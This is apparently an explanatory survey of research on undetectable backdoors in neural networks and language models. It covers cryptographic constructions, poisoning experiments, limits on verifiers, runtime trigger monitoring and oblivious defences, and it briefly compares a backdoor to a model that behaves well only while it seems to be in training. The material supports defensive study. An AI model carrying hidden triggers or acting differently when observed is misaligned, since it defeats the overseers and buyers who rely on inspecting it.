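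*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs of this kind. Its black-box theorem, which covers every kind of model, assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and almost all of modern cryptography depends on their existence.

Examiners who can read the weights may be able to see that somebody has altered the network, but the black-box theorem implies that, without the attacker's secret key, they can't efficiently find any input on which it differs from the original. A buyer might therefore have good reason to reject a network but be unable to demonstrate the backdoor. This backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

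### White-box proofs

The white-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues covers much simpler networks, those trained with random Fourier features. This method uses a single hidden layer with random weights and trains only the output layer. Even with the weights and the training data, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored network from a clean one. The proof assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard, the same problems that underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. A similar theorem covers ReLU networks with one random hidden layer, under a different assumption.

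Because of this theorem, a buyer needs more than proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. The buyer would also have to supply the random numbers or check where they came from. However, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that with the Fourier-feature backdoor, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that mislead the network at least as well as the attacker's do, so the key gives the attacker no extra power.

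*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) proves the broadest white-box theorem. It covers any training method, provided that the supplier obfuscates the finished network, which means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be obfuscated so well that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs of similar size that behave identically. The resulting backdoor is both undetectable and non-replicable. The method extends to language models under a further assumption about hiding messages in text.

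In this theorem the clean networks are obfuscated too, so it doesn't apply to a buyer who accepts only unobfuscated weights. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and known methods for this kind of obfuscation are far too slow for practical use.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability for a narrower class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random table of weights that compresses *n* inputs into *m* numbers. The remaining layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. Even an examiner with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs compressed to 100 numbers, the bound would be about 0.1, so the best examiner would be right about 55% of the time.

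This backdoor lets the trainer change any input greatly while keeping the network's output almost the same, rather than using a trigger to force a target label. It could make a recognition system confuse two unrelated images. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find such pairs of inputs. Clean networks of this type also have these pairs. The main difference is that the backdoored network's trainer knows how to find them, so the weights contain almost nothing for an examiner to detect.

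### A proof for pretrained image classifiers

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extend the theory to image classifiers that people use, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Their theorem assumes that a faint pattern involving only a few unknown coordinates is hard to detect in high-dimensional random noise, and that the original classifier gives nearly all its answers by a clear margin. Under these assumptions, no efficient examiner can tell the backdoored classifier from a reference copy with an advantage over guessing that stays above a fixed level as the layers get wider. The theorem gives no rate at which the advantage shrinks.

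The reference copy is the original classifier with random noise added to some of its weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this is a fair comparison because the noise is too small to change the classifier's answers, so a detector should treat the copy as clean. In their tests, the original and the reference gave the same answer on 97.2% to 99.97% of images. But the theorem doesn't rule out a detector that picks up the noise itself. Such a detector would reject both the reference and the backdoored classifier, which would do a buyer little harm if honest suppliers don't add noise. A buyer with the original weights could also see that somebody had changed them.

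The team tested the attack on three architectures and three image collections, using ten random seeds for each combination. Three scanners, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of only 0.12. The backdoored vision transformer for CIFAR-10 was 97.3% accurate, compared with 97.5% for the original, and the trigger worked 99.6% of the time. On the same images, the backdoored ResNet-18 averaged 78.3% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the reference. An examiner who knew what accuracy to expect could usually have identified the backdoored ResNet-18 by testing its accuracy. The theorem is about ever wider layers, so this result doesn't contradict it, but it shows that a backdoor in a network of practical size can be easier to detect than the theorem suggests.

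### What this means for formal verifiers

White-box undetectability also limits sound verifiers. Suppose small changes to the input can alter a backdoored network's answer but not a clean network's, and a verifier checks for this. A sound verifier would never certify a backdoored network. If it ran in polynomial time and certified 10% of the clean networks, an examiner could guess "clean" for certified networks and "backdoored" for the rest. The examiner would be right 55% of the time, an advantage of 0.1, which white-box undetectability rules out.

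If a backdoor is undetectable, no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than chance at telling backdoored networks from clean ones once the networks are large enough. A sound verifier never certifies a network that lacks the property, so an efficient one must answer "unknown" for almost all of the clean networks too. Goldwasser and colleagues reach the same conclusion about robustness certificates in general. A complete verifier that takes exponential time can still tell the two kinds of network apart if the property holds for one and fails for the other.

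### Why neither kind of result implies the other

Wurm's worst-case theorem is about deciding whether a network has a patch that works on every input, and it holds even if nobody planted one. The cryptographic theorems, in contrast, are about deciding which of two procedures produced the network.

A problem can be very hard in the worst case and still be easy for almost every network an attacker could generate. Wurm's classification would then still be correct, but there might be no one-way functions and so no backdoors based on them. Conversely, an undetectable backdoor shows that one particular family of networks is hard to tell apart, but, as Wurm notes, it doesn't show where the general trigger problem stands in the polynomial hierarchy.

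If P were equal to NP, both limits would disappear, because the polynomial hierarchy would collapse and one-way functions wouldn't exist. The statistical result of Bogdanov and colleagues would partly survive, since the two kinds of network would still look almost the same. But anyone could find the colliding inputs, so the backdoor would no longer give its owner an advantage.

### Attackers who control only the training data

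All of these undetectable backdoors require the attacker to control the weights or the randomness of training. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to someone else's training data has much less freedom. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose secret trigger rule affects training only by determining which examples are labeled with the bad output.

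In this setting, a successful attack is a way of learning the trigger rule. Training on labelled examples produces a model that misbehaves on new triggers and behaves normally on other inputs, so anyone can test whether an input meets the rule by checking whether the model misbehaves. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get a working copy of the rule. So if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, no efficient training can plant it. This also holds for a rule that depends on a secret key, because the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

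To test this, Kaneko fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Each rule multiplied the numbers by secret weights, added the results and took the remainder after division by 1,024. The sequence was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. In the easy version, only one weight, at a secret position, was non-zero, while in the hard version all 16 weights were random. A second copy of each model, trained on equally many labelled examples, served as the defender, classifying sequences as triggers or non-triggers. The table shows the range of results across the four models with 10,000 triggers in the training data. Guessing would give 50%.

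| Trigger rule | Attacker's model on its training examples | Attacker's model on new examples | Defender's model on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised many of their training examples but learned nothing that worked on new ones. The defender also failed, but there was no working backdoor to reconstruct.

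In a second experiment, the backdoor fired only if a prompt contained every string in a chosen set of up to ten. The attacker and the defender needed almost the same number of examples to reach 95% accuracy. Kaneko then replaced the defender's correct labels with labels from the backdoored model, using a trigger-inversion program to suggest inputs. This worked just as well with one or two strings but took somewhat more examples with three to eight. With ten strings, most runs didn't reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

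The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, but Kaneko acknowledges that representative examples can be hard to get when the trigger is sparse. In the number experiment, half of all random sequences were triggers. With the three-token passphrase, a defender would have to draw about 3 × 10¹⁶ random prompts to collect 250 examples, while an attacker can write that many in moments. The theorem is most useful after an attack, when a defender can find triggered inputs in the logs and use them to learn the whole rule.

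### Spotting a trigger when it arrives

A defender may not need to find the trigger in advance, because a monitor might be able to recognise a triggered input when it reaches the network. Christiano and colleagues study this task as a four-step game.

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution *D* and a clean function *f* from some class of functions that answer 0 or 1.

2. The referee draws a random input *x*\* from *D* to be the trigger.

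3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x*\*, but may differ from *f* on at most a share *p* of all inputs.

4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which. The defender can read the whole description of the function.

The limit in the third step, *ε* in the paper, caps the trigger density. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who knew it before choosing *f* could make the two cases identical. For example, suppose each function answers 1 on exactly one input. The attacker could make the clean function answer 1 on *x*\* and the backdoored function answer 1 on some other random input. In both cases, the defender would receive a function that answers 1 on one random input, and a second input unrelated to that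 one.

If computing time is unlimited, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number *d* of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, so it measures how flexible the class is. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(*dp*)),

where Θ(*dp*) stands for *dp* multiplied by a factor that stays between two fixed limits. The defender almost always wins if *p* is much smaller than 1/*d*. A rarer trigger is therefore easier to recognise.

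The defender can detect a trigger by learning a new function from about 1/(5*p*) random inputs, labelled by the suspect function. At least 80% of the time, this sample contains no input on which the clean and backdoored functions differ, so the backdoor does not affect the new function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and reports a trigger if most of the new functions label the suspicious input differently from the suspect function. With enough repetitions, the chance of an error is at most about 15*dp*, which is 1.5% for *d* = 1,000 and a one-in-a-million trigger.

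The threshold of 1/*d* is also the natural limit. If the class can label *d* inputs in every possible way, the attacker can use only those inputs and change the label of one. The backdoored function then has a density of 1/*d* and looks as plausible as any other function in the class.

### Which defences are fast enough?

The voting strategy takes exponential time in general. A fast version exists for every class that is efficiently PAC learnable, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, learn an approximately correct function from random examples. Christiano and colleagues also prove that no fast defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, under the same assumptions about one-way functions and obfuscation that Kalavasis and colleagues use. For that class, an efficient defender can do hardly better than guess, even with both the trigger and the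 complete circuit.

Some classes of functions allow a defence that is faster than learning. A decision tree checks input bits one at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If the input bits are random, a leaf that takes *k* checks to reach receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. The defender only has to count the checks for a suspect input and raise an alarm if there are too many.

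Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and *p* is 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, as for the passphrase. If the trigger reached its leaf within 23 questions in both the clean and the backdoored tree, the two trees would differ on at least 2⁻⁴⁶ of all inputs, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is more than *p*. The trigger must therefore go through more than 23 questions in at least one of the trees. In the clean tree, a random input goes through that many with a probability of at most 1,000/2²⁴, or about one in 17,000, so a long path is strong evidence of a backdoor.

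This defence examines how the function reached its answer, without running it on any other input. A similar defence for a network might look for rare internal patterns, but an example in the paper, found by Thomas Read, suggests that this could miss a backdoor. The example is a logical formula whose backdoor fires on only one of 2ⁿ inputs. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each possible combination of values at least one time in eight, so a monitor that checked the gates one by one would detect nothing unusual when the trigger arrived.

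Christiano and colleagues became interested in this game because a model that behaves well only while it appears to be in training resembles a backdoored function. They say the comparison is imperfect because nobody chooses such a model's trigger at random. They also have doubts about using learning as the defence against such a model, because a similar learning process produced its bad behaviour.

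### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) discusses methods that make a backdoor harmless without determining whether there is one. It compares them to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 999,999, returning to 0 after 999,999, and somebody has planted an error that affects only the sum of one pair, *x* and *y*. The user can usually avoid the error by picking a random number *u*, asking for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asking for the sum of the two results, which equals *x* + *y* because *u* cancels out. The program receives the bad pair only if *u* is 0 or *y*, a chance of about two in a million. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the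 most common answer makes an error even less likely.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same principle to models whose correct answers follow a suitable mathematical rule, and prove that it works when the rule is close to a linear or polynomial function. If the rule is close to linear, for example, they can work out the answer for one input from the model's answers to several others. Each of those other inputs alone looks like an ordinary random input, so a sparse trigger is unlikely to be among them. For some yes-or-no rules, including those that depend on only a few input bits, the approach can produce an entire clean model. All the methods need only black-box access, so they work even against backdoors that nobody can detect from the weights.

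Randomised smoothing, a simpler defence, adds random noise to the input and averages the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that this neutralises triggers that change the input by much less than the noise does, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change. Smoothing also fails if an attacker corrupts the model's answers on every input close to a chosen one, which barely affects overall accuracy. The 2024 methods avoid this problem because they query the model on inputs drawn from the whole distribution.

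The two theories of defence make opposite assumptions about what the attacker controls. In the monitoring game, the attacker chooses the input distribution but the trigger is random, whereas in the 2024 paper the attacker chooses which input to corrupt but has no control over the distribution or the correct answers. The 2024 paper's guarantee therefore needs assumptions only about the task, not about the supplied model. Nobody has shown that labelling photographs or continuing a text is close to any of the rules the theorems cover, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work for real models.
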